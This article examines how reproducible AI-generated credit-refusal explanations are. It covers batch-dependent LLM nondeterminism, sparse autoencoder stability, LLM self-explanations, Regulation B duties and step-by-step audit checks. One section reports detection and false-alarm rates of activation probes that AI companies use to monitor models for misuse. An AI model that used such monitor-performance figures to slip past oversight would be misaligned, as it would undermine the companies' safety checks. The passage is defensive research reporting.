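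A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software normally converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. When a setting called temperature is 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

A large language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

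This happens because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the arithmetic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers. With one request, the software may split the sum between two processors to keep both busy, but with four requests it can give each processor whole sums to add.

The order of addition matters because of rounding, as it does when an explanation job runs in parallel. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a token's score is the sum of 100 and seven terms of 0.4. If one processor adds them in order, the total rounds back to 100 after each step. If two processors add four numbers each, the first gets 100 and the second gets 1.6, and the total rounds to 102. Another token with a score of 101 would rank above this one in the first case and below it in the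 second.

Real rounding errors are so small that they change the model's choice of token only when the top two are nearly tied. But the model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so one change can alter the rest of the answer.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes differences in a language model's output for the same request to changes in how many requests are batched together. Identical batches give identical results, but customers can't see or control how many other requests are in the batch, so the variation looks random to them. The lab rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because a typical language model's forward pass contains no operation that depends on that order.

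In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the server load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. A model has fewer chances to diverge in a one-word decision than in a worked solution, so a lender should measure the rate of changed answers on its own prompts.

The same rounding errors affect attribution scores, because the explainer's passes also run in batches. A lender can include the full letter several times among the coalitions and see how much its log probability varies. Differences of that size between coalitions may come from rounding rather than from the missing words.

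### What deterministic serving costs

The usual way to make a language model's answers reproducible is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, this made all 1,000 answers identical. On a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an overhead of 34% for SGLang, a popular program for running language models.

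Later tests showed much larger slowdowns. Xin and colleagues ran two models on four GPUs and compared the normal and deterministic modes of SGLang and its main rival, vLLM. The deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's deterministic mode reduced tokens per second by up to 74%. It can also slow other users' requests on the same server. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of 11 requests needed a deterministic answer, but the whole batch slowed by 56%.

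Newer research systems recover much of the speed lost in deterministic modes. CoRun pads every batch to the same size during text generation and processes each new prompt separately. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode, but it wastes computation when few requests are active. Detent keeps the fast routines and fixes in advance the values that the software uses to choose between them. It took 4% to 17% longer per token than normal serving. A company that relies on the built-in modes still faces a considerably larger slowdown, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes as an intentional trade-off for reproducibility.

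A deterministic mode doesn't guarantee identical results for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared complete lists of next-token scores bit for bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode produced identical scores in every test. With Gemma 3 4B, one version of that mode did so in only 193 of 296 tests that varied the batch, and in none of the 90 tests that split a long prompt into different pieces. Such mismatches don't always change the text, but a lender should test its own model before promising an auditor identical answers. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, produced identical scores in all 5,488 tests across seven models, but even this guarantee covers only a fixed model, software version and type of hardware.

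A deterministic rerun also may not reproduce an answer the lender first generated in normal mode, so the lender has to either use deterministic mode when it makes the decision or store the original answer and its token probabilities. If only a few decisions need this treatment, LLM-42's method may take less computation. It generates the answer in normal mode, checks it with a deterministic calculation and regenerates any tokens that fail the check. A lender that uses a vendor's hosted model usually can't control any of this, so it should store every answer.

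### Features from sparse autoencoders

Explanations can also come from inside the model. As a language model reads a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

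Here $h$ is the list of activations, $z$ shows how strongly each feature is active, and $\hat h$ is the reconstructed list. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the features to zero. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Researchers then look at the text that activates a feature and give the feature a label, such as "adverbs of frequency".

The dictionary depends on the random seed used to start training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other and compared their directions, meaning the weights that connect each feature to the activations. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Only 30%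 of the features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, and 42% for a much smaller model.

A feature with a clear label may not reappear in another autoencoder. One of two autoencoders had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and the label predicted well when the feature would be active, but the other autoencoder had no close match.

Later work suggests that the missing features often represent the same information in another way. Suppose one autoencoder has features in the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3). Each set can represent every point in three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 0.67, so the test finds no shared features.

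Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found this pattern in 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, a small language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This is more than Paulo and Belrose found, perhaps partly because these autoencoders were smaller and the matching rule was looser. The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same space in each autoencoder. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still had a much smaller effect on the model's predictions.

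More training data helps, but the usual quality checks don't show how much data is enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs with a reference run on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the autoencoder reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the reference, compared with 29% with 50 million tokens.

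Feature stability also depends on how many features are active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single training run distinguished stable from unstable features fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87. A company may therefore be able to find its unstable features without training many autoencoders.

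### The Barclays proposal

Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, propose interpreting financial firms' language models by examining their internal workings. Both work in quantitative analytics at the British bank Barclays. They list uses such as chatbots, regulatory compliance and algorithmic trading, and argue that the models' lack of transparency is a serious problem in such a regulated industry. Bochman (2026), in *Beyond the black box*, summarises a talk by Tatsat on the same subject and lists sparse autoencoders among its topics.

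For monitoring, a bank could record how often each feature is active in a day's customer messages and compare the result with an earlier period. If a feature for complaints about fees became twice as common, staff could read some of the messages that activated it. This works much like attribution drift monitoring and needs only one pass per message. But it requires access to the activations, which vendors of closed models don't usually provide.

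Seed dependence limits which feature averages such a monitor can compare. An autoencoder with fixed weights gives the same features for the same activations, so the bank should store it with the model. If the bank retrains the autoencoder, feature 512 may represent something else, and the old averages can't be compared with new ones. Tracking only features that reappear across several seeds would reduce this problem. The bank would also have to test whether changing a feature changes the model's answer, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

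### Small classifiers on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate the probability of one thing, such as that a request is harmful. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer and eight billion parameters, probing one layer takes about 4,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly eight billion for the model itself.

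The best production figures come from AI companies that use probes to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compared probes with language models that judged whether the same prompts were harmful. The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. It missed 8.6% of short harmful prompts, the same share as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.3% for Gemini.

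Combining a probe with a language model can work better than using either alone. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. One such combination had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

Anthropic uses a similar design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a probe screens every conversation and a classifier that uses more compute checks the suspicious ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a slightly larger probe, with about 350,000 parameters, built for a Reflection AI model.

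| Source | Computing cost | Detection and false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kramár and colleagues, probe alone | Less than 1/10,000 of a language-model classifier | Missed 8.6% of short harmful prompts and flagged 0.7% of ordinary ones |
| Cunningham and colleagues, probe and second classifier | Less than 1/40 of running a language-model classifier on everything | Flagged 0.05% of production traffic |
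| Alfano and colleagues, probe alone | 0.6% fewer tokens per second, plus one extra GPU | Detected 93.1% of harmful passages, with a limit of 5% false alarms on harmless validation conversations |

These error rates measure different things. Anthropic's 0.05% includes both correct and incorrect flags and doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed. Reflection AI's 5% limit would allow 50,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. But the company chose difficult harmless examples, so the rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower.

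Probes also vary with the training seed, but this variation is easier to measure than it is for sparse autoencoders. A probe's output has a fixed meaning, so a company can test differently seeded probes on the same labelled cases. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds. Choosing the seed with the best validation result instead of a typical one reduced the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while choosing the best design instead of the simplest reduced it by 3.9 points, from 6.4% to 2.5%.

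A probe detects only what its training labels describe, so it can't replace an explanation of a loan decision. Detecting information also doesn't show that the model used it. A probe might detect an applicant's age in the activations even if age had no effect on the answer. To check, the lender could change the age in the letter and see whether the probability of "review" changes.

### The model's own account of its reasons

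The lender can also ask the model why it recommended a review. A 200-token reply takes 200 generation steps, which require far less computing than thousands of passes through the letter. The reply can express things that a list of scores can't, such as "the letter says the applicant is employed, but the payslip is from a job that ended in March". A loan officer can check that claim against the documents.

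When a large language model is asked to explain an answer it has already given, it writes the explanation as it writes any other text, by choosing likely next tokens. The explanation is therefore not a record of the calculation that produced the answer, and a likely reason for the decision may not be the one that mattered. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, whereas reasoning written before the answer can, because the model reads that text as it continues.

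A model's explanations of the same decision can differ for several reasons. Normal sampling can draw different tokens each time, and even at temperature 0, a different batch size can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The wording of the question also matters, so "Why did you recommend a review?" can produce different reasons from "Which document caused the most concern?" If a decision has several good reasons, the model may mention some in one reply and others in the next.

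Asking the model ten times shows which reasons are stable. If the payslip appears in nine replies and a recent change of address in three, the lender should be cautious about citing the address. But the model could repeat a wrong reason ten times, so a better test is to change the fact cited in the reply. If the lender substitutes a current payslip and the probability of "review" drops from 0.90 to 0.30, the payslip affected the answer. If the probability stays at 0.90, either the payslip didn't matter or another reason was enough on its own. Changing both facts together can help distinguish these cases, and each test takes only one more pass.

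## What inconsistent explanations do to an audit

A US lender that refuses someone credit has to give reasons, whether the decision came from a scorecard, a tree model or a large language model. If rerunning the explanation gives different reasons, an auditor has to work out whether the lender misinformed the applicant, kept a poor record or did nothing wrong.

### The duty to give reasons

The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which sets out how lenders must follow it. A refused applicant has a right to a statement of specific reasons, which must include the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Telling applicants only that their score was too low isn't enough. Regulation B's official interpretation adds several rules:

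- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must give the actual reason even if its link with creditworthiness isn't obvious, such as the age of a car.
- The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees these rules, applied them to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The CFPB told lenders not to use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation.

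The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025. That removed the warning about validation, the passage most relevant to run-to-run variation, but the duty remains. Shanklin and colleagues note that the withdrawal didn't affect the Act or the official interpretation, and that a 2026 rule left the notice requirements in place. The 2026 rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic is still illegal, and a notice that gives the real grounds for a refusal can help expose it.

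In the European Union, the main ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the customer's data, and that a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result.

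An auditor can check a counterfactual explanation more easily than a ranking of features. Suppose a simple model's predicted risk falls by 0.02 for each extra €1,000 of savings and rises by 0.01 for each extra €1,000 borrowed. If an applicant's risk is 0.06 above the cut-off, the lender can say that €3,000 more in savings, or a loan €6,000 smaller, would have led to approval. The auditor can confirm this by running the model once for each change, and will get the same result every time.

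The EU's AI Act also classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

### Supervisory guidance for banks

US bank supervisors have published guidance on models, but auditors can't enforce it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 in April. It describes sound ways to validate, monitor and document models. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover a language model that reads applicants'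 letters.

The Federal Reserve defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. KernelSHAP arguably fits this definition because it samples coalitions and fits a regression. A bank could therefore reasonably treat its explainer as a model that needs its own validation.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

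In November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title comes from the agency's new term for AI. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions but sets no expectations for banks and doesn't change their legal duties. In the framework, the OCC acknowledges that AI's complexity can make an outcome harder to explain, and suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This matters for explanations because scores that are accurate on average can still produce the wrong reasons for one applicant.

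NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework for ignoring the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Lenders already have to give reasons for a refusal, so the audits would add more than the guarantee. But auditors would first need a standard for deciding whether the reasons are correct.

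### From an unstable ranking to a missing reason

The argument that unstable explanations break the notice rules runs as follows:

1. A notice must include every principal reason.
2. The lender takes its reasons from the top of a ranking of attribution scores.
3. Rerunning the explainer can change which features are at the top.
4. Therefore, some notices leave out a principal reason.

The rule about omissions comes from the official interpretation, but how lenders choose their reasons is less certain. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then computes the factors' Shapley values, using one approved profile instead of the background dataset, and lists the factors with the highest values.

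This procedure takes reasons from a ranking, but it averages over every order of the factors, so it makes no random draws. A lender that followed it would get the same list on every rerun, as would one that used TreeSHAP with fixed background rows. Ten factors need only 1,024 model evaluations, which would take about a tenth of a second at the speed of Hwang and colleagues' timed job. The argument therefore applies only to lenders whose explainers use random sampling, and it isn't clear how many do.

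For those lenders, the published reruns set a minimum for how often a list is wrong. If two runs list different top-three features, at least one list differs from the exact top three, so the share of wrong lists is at least half the share of pairs that disagree. For the transformer that Hwang and colleagues tested with 100 random background rows, at least 14% of lists on German Credit and 24% on Give Me Some Credit must be wrong. These figures cover all test cases, so the share among refused applicants could be higher or lower.

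Two different lists can both include every principal reason, depending on how many the applicant has. Suppose every notice lists three features. If an applicant has two principal reasons, both lists can include them. If there are exactly three, at most one of the lists is complete. If there are four, any list of three leaves out at least one, however stable the ranking is.

### Does freedom of method excuse the variation?

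A lender could correctly reply that the law doesn't prescribe a method. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who barely passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These methods can give the same person different reasons, as the earlier example with two background datasets showed, and either list is acceptable.

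This freedom covers the choice of method, but it's a weaker defence for random errors within one method. Both examples in the official interpretation compare the applicant with averages, which stay the same if the lender repeats the calculation on the same records. If a lender says its reasons are the features with the highest Shapley values against all past applicants, those values are also fixed. Each run only estimates them, so if two runs rank the features differently, at least one ranking is wrong.

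The lender could instead define its method as "one run of KernelSHAP with seed 7", making that run's output correct by definition. The model would still have scored every feature on the list. But the seed did not affect the decision to refuse the loan. If seed 8 would have put a different feature in the notice, the lender can't easily argue that seed 7 identified the principal reasons for the refusal. The legal texts don't mention random sampling, so a court could see this differently.

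### When nearly tied features change places

A lender could also reply that features that swap ranks between runs are nearly tied, so any of them is a fair reason to give. In the loan example, savings scores 0.220 and loan size 0.215. A notice that named one rather than the other would not seriously mislead any applicant.

But if both are principal reasons, a notice with only one of them is incomplete, so the lender should list both. The official interpretation doesn't fix the number of reasons, although it states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. In many cases, a notice can therefore include all the tied reasons. In case 187, where the five runs had five different top-three lists, the four features with the highest median scores would fit in one notice.

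The reply also fails if the sampling error is large. Suppose an applicant's third and fourth features have exact scores of 0.08 and 0.04, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The fourth feature will outrank the third in about 17% of runs, although it contributes half as much. Halving the standard deviation would cut this to about 3%.

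For this reason, a lender should define ties by the size of the scores rather than by whether features sometimes change places. If features that change places counted as tied, sampling too few coalitions would make almost every feature a tie, and the lender would end up accepting poor estimates. The lender could, for example, include any feature whose score is at least 90% of the third-highest score, up to a total of four features. Reruns could still add or drop the fourth reason, because some features will fall close to the 90% line, but the top three would change only if the estimates were too imprecise.

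### Which calculation identifies a principal reason?

All of this assumes that the principal reasons are the features with the highest Shapley values. Neither Regulation B nor its official interpretation says so. Shanklin and colleagues' main contribution is a way to examine such assumptions. They show that a faithfulness test involves three choices:

- which altered versions of the applicant's data to compare with the original
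- which changes in the model's output count in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results into one number

They describe eight published tests in these terms and conclude that the tests disagree mainly because they measure different things. More precise measurement can't settle such a disagreement. An auditor has to choose a test that fits what a credit notice claims, what the rules require and what the notice is for.

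These considerations mostly support the same choice of comparison group. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving the loan, so the natural comparison is with approved applicants. The notice should also help applicants see where they fell short, which favours a comparison with people who were only just approved. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this choice, but its published example uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

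How to treat interactions is harder to settle. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log odds if the lender replaces this factor alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
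| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A two-reason notice based on Shapley values lists missed payments and inquiries, but fixing either of the two problems it leaves out would help the applicant more. If the credit-use figure were a mistake in the record, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

But replacing one factor at a time can miss factors that matter. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Replacing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose this test as the rule for choosing principal reasons. They conclude that a lender that ranks factors by Shapley values has to justify the way those values divide joint effects among the factors.

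An auditor can't find this problem by rerunning the explanation. The exact Shapley values in the table would rank missed payments and inquiries first every time, but the auditor could still object to the notice.

Some other calculations clearly measure the wrong thing. Sudjianto and Burakov study how much a credit characteristic adds to a lender's knowledge of default risk once the rest of the record is known. If people with the same remaining record have a 10% risk of default, and the applicant's use of credit raises that to 20%, the odds of default are multiplied by 2.25. This figure is useful to a credit analyst, but Sudjianto and Burakov stress that it isn't a reason for refusal. A characteristic can add little new information about default and still have a large effect on the model's score. The notice has to describe what the lender scored, so it must be based on how the model used the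 characteristic.

### Choosing a convenient run

Run-to-run variation also allows a lender to choose its reasons. Suppose a feature is in the top three in 60% of runs, and the lender would rather not mention it. If the lender makes $n$ independent runs, the probability that at least one leaves the feature out is

$$1-0.6^{\,n}$$

If a lender runs the explanation ten times, the probability that at least one run produces the list it wants is 0.994. The lender can send the applicant that list and discard the others. At 9.6 seconds per run, ten runs take 96 seconds.

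| Share of runs in which the feature is in the top three | Chance that at least one of 2 runs omits it | At least one of 5 | At least one of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 64% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 80% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| 95% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 99% | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Stable explanations make it harder for a lender to hide a feature by rerunning the explainer. If the feature is listed in 99% of runs, the lender would need about 100 runs on average to get one that omits it. A lender can also change what the explainer measures by choosing a different background dataset, and some choices can hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

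Choosing among runs undermines one purpose of the notice. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons. A lender that can pick from several lists of reasons can give an innocent-looking one for a refusal that depended mainly on something else.

An auditor can't detect this from one notice, because an honest lender could have got the same list by chance. Many notices together provide better evidence. Suppose the auditor takes 100 refusals in which fresh reruns list the feature about 60% of the time. An honest lender that ran the explainer once per applicant would have named the feature in 60 of the 100 notices, give or take five. A lender that ran it twice per applicant and left the feature out whenever either run omitted it would have named the feature in about 36. With ten runs per applicant, it would have named the feature in fewer than one on average.

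This test works less well if the lender used one set of background rows for every applicant. The explanations then share some of their error, so an unusual set of rows could lower the feature's rank in many notices at once. To check for this, the auditor can recompute the explanations with many other random sets and see whether the lender's set gives an unusually favourable result.

### Failed replication, wrong reasons and changed models

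When two runs disagree, the auditor could be looking at any of these problems:

- **Failed replication:** the auditor can't get the original scores by repeating the job from the lender's record.
- **Wrong reason:** the notice leaves out a principal reason, judged by a precise version of the lender's own method.
- **Changed model:** the auditor is explaining a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

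If the scores fail to replicate, the record or the software is at fault, but the notice may still be right, because small differences in the scores can leave the order of the reasons unchanged. A notice can also be wrong when the scores replicate perfectly, because rerunning the explanation with the same seed repeats the same errors.

A changed model can produce different reasons without any error. Lin and Wang argue that explanations should stay consistent when a lender recalibrates its model, because large changes could create compliance risks. Frequent changes do deserve an investigation, but a notice has to describe the model that made the decision. An auditor needs the stored model file to identify that model, because different models can be almost equally accurate. The 100 models that Lin and Wang trained had AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781.

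A simple recalibration is easier to check. If the lender only multiplies the model's log odds by 1.1 and adds a constant, all SHAP scores on that scale grow by 10% and their order stays the same. But Sudjianto and Burakov point out that if the comparison group is everyone within a fixed distance of the cut-off, recalibration can change who belongs to it, which may change the reasons.

### An auditor's steps

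The checks work best in this order, because each one rules out a cause that would confuse the next.

1. **Reproduce the prediction.** Run the stored application through the stored model and compare the result with the logged risk, on the same output scale. Do the same for about 100 other cases, since two models can agree on one applicant by chance. If the predictions differ by more than rounding error, the model, the data or the preprocessing has changed, and comparing explanations is pointless until the lender finds the original.
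2. **Check the totals.** The stored scores plus the reference level should equal the prediction. Recalculate the reference level as well, by averaging the model's predictions over the stored background rows. If it doesn't match, the lender used other rows.
3. **Repeat the original job.** Use the recorded seed, settings and software versions. If the scores don't match, change one setting at a time to find the cause.
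4. **Rerun with new seeds.** Twenty runs take just over three minutes at 9.6 seconds each. Redraw the background rows only if the lender's method treats them as a random sample. Count how often each feature reaches the list.
5. **Calculate the scores precisely.** Use the lender's stated method and comparison group, but with exact computation or a much larger budget. For a model with ten features, evaluating every coalition against 36,000 training rows takes about an hour at the speed of the timed job.
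6. **Test the stated reasons directly.** Replace each listed factor with values from people who just passed, first alone and then in pairs, and see how far the predicted risk falls. This can reveal joint effects that the ranking hides.
7. **Repeat the checks on a random sample of refusals.** If 300 notices contain no wrong reasons, the auditor can be 95% confident that the overall rate is below about 1%.

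The precise calculation would take about 300 hours for that many cases, or about 13 hours with 1,600 background rows instead of 36,000. But rankings can still change between runs with the smaller set, so the auditor should use all 36,000 rows whenever the scores are close.

The results point to different conclusions.

| Prediction matches the log | Scores replicate | Notice agrees with the precise calculation | Conclusion |
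| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Can't tell | Can't tell | Something other than the explainer has changed, so the audit can't yet judge the notice |
| Yes | No | Yes | The record is incomplete or the software has changed, but the reasons stand |
| Yes | Yes | No | The explanation is repeatable, but the notice is wrong |
| Yes | No | No | The record and the notice are both faulty |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The audit found no fault under the lender's method |

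Suppose the applicant in the loan example received a notice with two reasons, savings and payment history. The stored scores are 0.230 for savings, 0.190 for payment history and 0.180 for loan size. They add up to 0.60, as they should, and repeating the job with the recorded seed gives the same numbers. But in 20 runs with new seeds, savings is in the top two 18 times, loan size 16 times and payment history six times. The exact scores are 0.220 for savings, 0.215 for loan size and 0.165 for payment history, so the notice should have listed loan size instead of payment history.

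The auditor can conclude that the notice left out a principal reason, even though the explanation was fully reproducible. Naming payment history was accurate because it accounts for more than a quarter of the total, but a notice listing all three reasons would have avoided the omission. Payment history ranked in the top two in six of the runs, so sampling error could easily have produced this notice, but the auditor can't tell from those runs whether the lender chose it on purpose.

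If the lender no longer has the original model, the auditor can't carry out most of these checks. Stored scores would show what the lender relied on, but the auditor couldn't tell whether the stated reason was wrong. The auditor should report this as a finding about the lender's records, not as proof that the applicant was misled.

### Weighing the remedies

Lenders can fix their settings in advance, store their scores, use exact methods or report results from several runs. These measures solve different problems.

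| Remedy | Prevents choosing among runs | Makes the reasons more accurate | Extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing settings in advance | Mostly | No | None |
| Storing the scores | Only if the lender logs every run | No | None |
| Exact methods | Yes, if the comparison group is fixed | Yes | Little for tree models, prohibitive for some others |
| Several runs | Only if the lender reports all of them | Yes, if it averages them | In proportion to the number of runs |

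A lender can fix its settings in advance by choosing the seed, budget, comparison group, number of reasons and rule for ties before explaining any refusals. If it derives each applicant's seed from the case number with a fixed formula, nobody can try several seeds for a difficult case. The lender could still test several formulas or background datasets beforehand and keep the one it liked best, unless an auditor supplies a random number for the formula and for drawing the background rows. The auditor also needs to check that the seed controls the draws, because in some versions of KernelSHAP it doesn't. These steps protect applicants from manipulation, but they don't reduce the error in the scores, so an applicant can still receive the wrong reasons by chance.

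Storing the scores takes the fewest resources of any measure, and there's little reason not to do it. It lets an auditor confirm that a notice matches the explanation behind it. But a lender that ran the job ten times could store only the run it used, so the log should number and record every run as it happens, in a form that staff can't edit later. A gap in the numbers would show that a record is missing.

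Exact methods are the strongest remedy for run-to-run variation because they remove it rather than record it. A lender with a tree model can compute exact scores against its whole training set and list the reasons directly. With another type of model, it can group the features into a dozen factors and evaluate all 4,096 coalitions, which takes about 38 seconds per applicant with 100 stored background rows. The lender can then get the same answer on every run without a seed. It still has to defend its comparison group, its factors and its treatment of joint effects.

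A lender can also choose a model it can explain exactly. If a neural network predicts only slightly better than a tree model, the gain may not be worth the risk of sending thousands of people the wrong reasons. A lender that can't validate its explanations has a weak defence under the accuracy rule, even without the CFPB's circular.

**Reporting several runs** is the best option for a lender that has to sample, because it shows an auditor how far the scores vary. But a few runs give only a rough picture. If a feature ranks in the top three in three of five runs, the true share of runs in which it ranks that high could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. If it ranks that high in 60 of 100 runs, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

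The lender should average the scores from all five runs rather than send one run to the applicant and file the rest. Averaging shrinks independent errors by a factor of about 2.2, which makes the ranking more reliable with no further computation. Five runs for each of 100,000 daily refusals would occupy about 56 GPUs, compared with 11 for single runs. The lender could use fewer GPUs by starting with two runs and adding more only if the lists differ or the scores around the last listed reason are close.

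The ranges belong in the audit file, where auditors can use them to see whether the decision to leave a feature out of the notice was close or clear-cut. Applicants don't need them, and would learn less from a notice that reads "savings or possibly loan size, depending on the run" than from one that plainly states both reasons.
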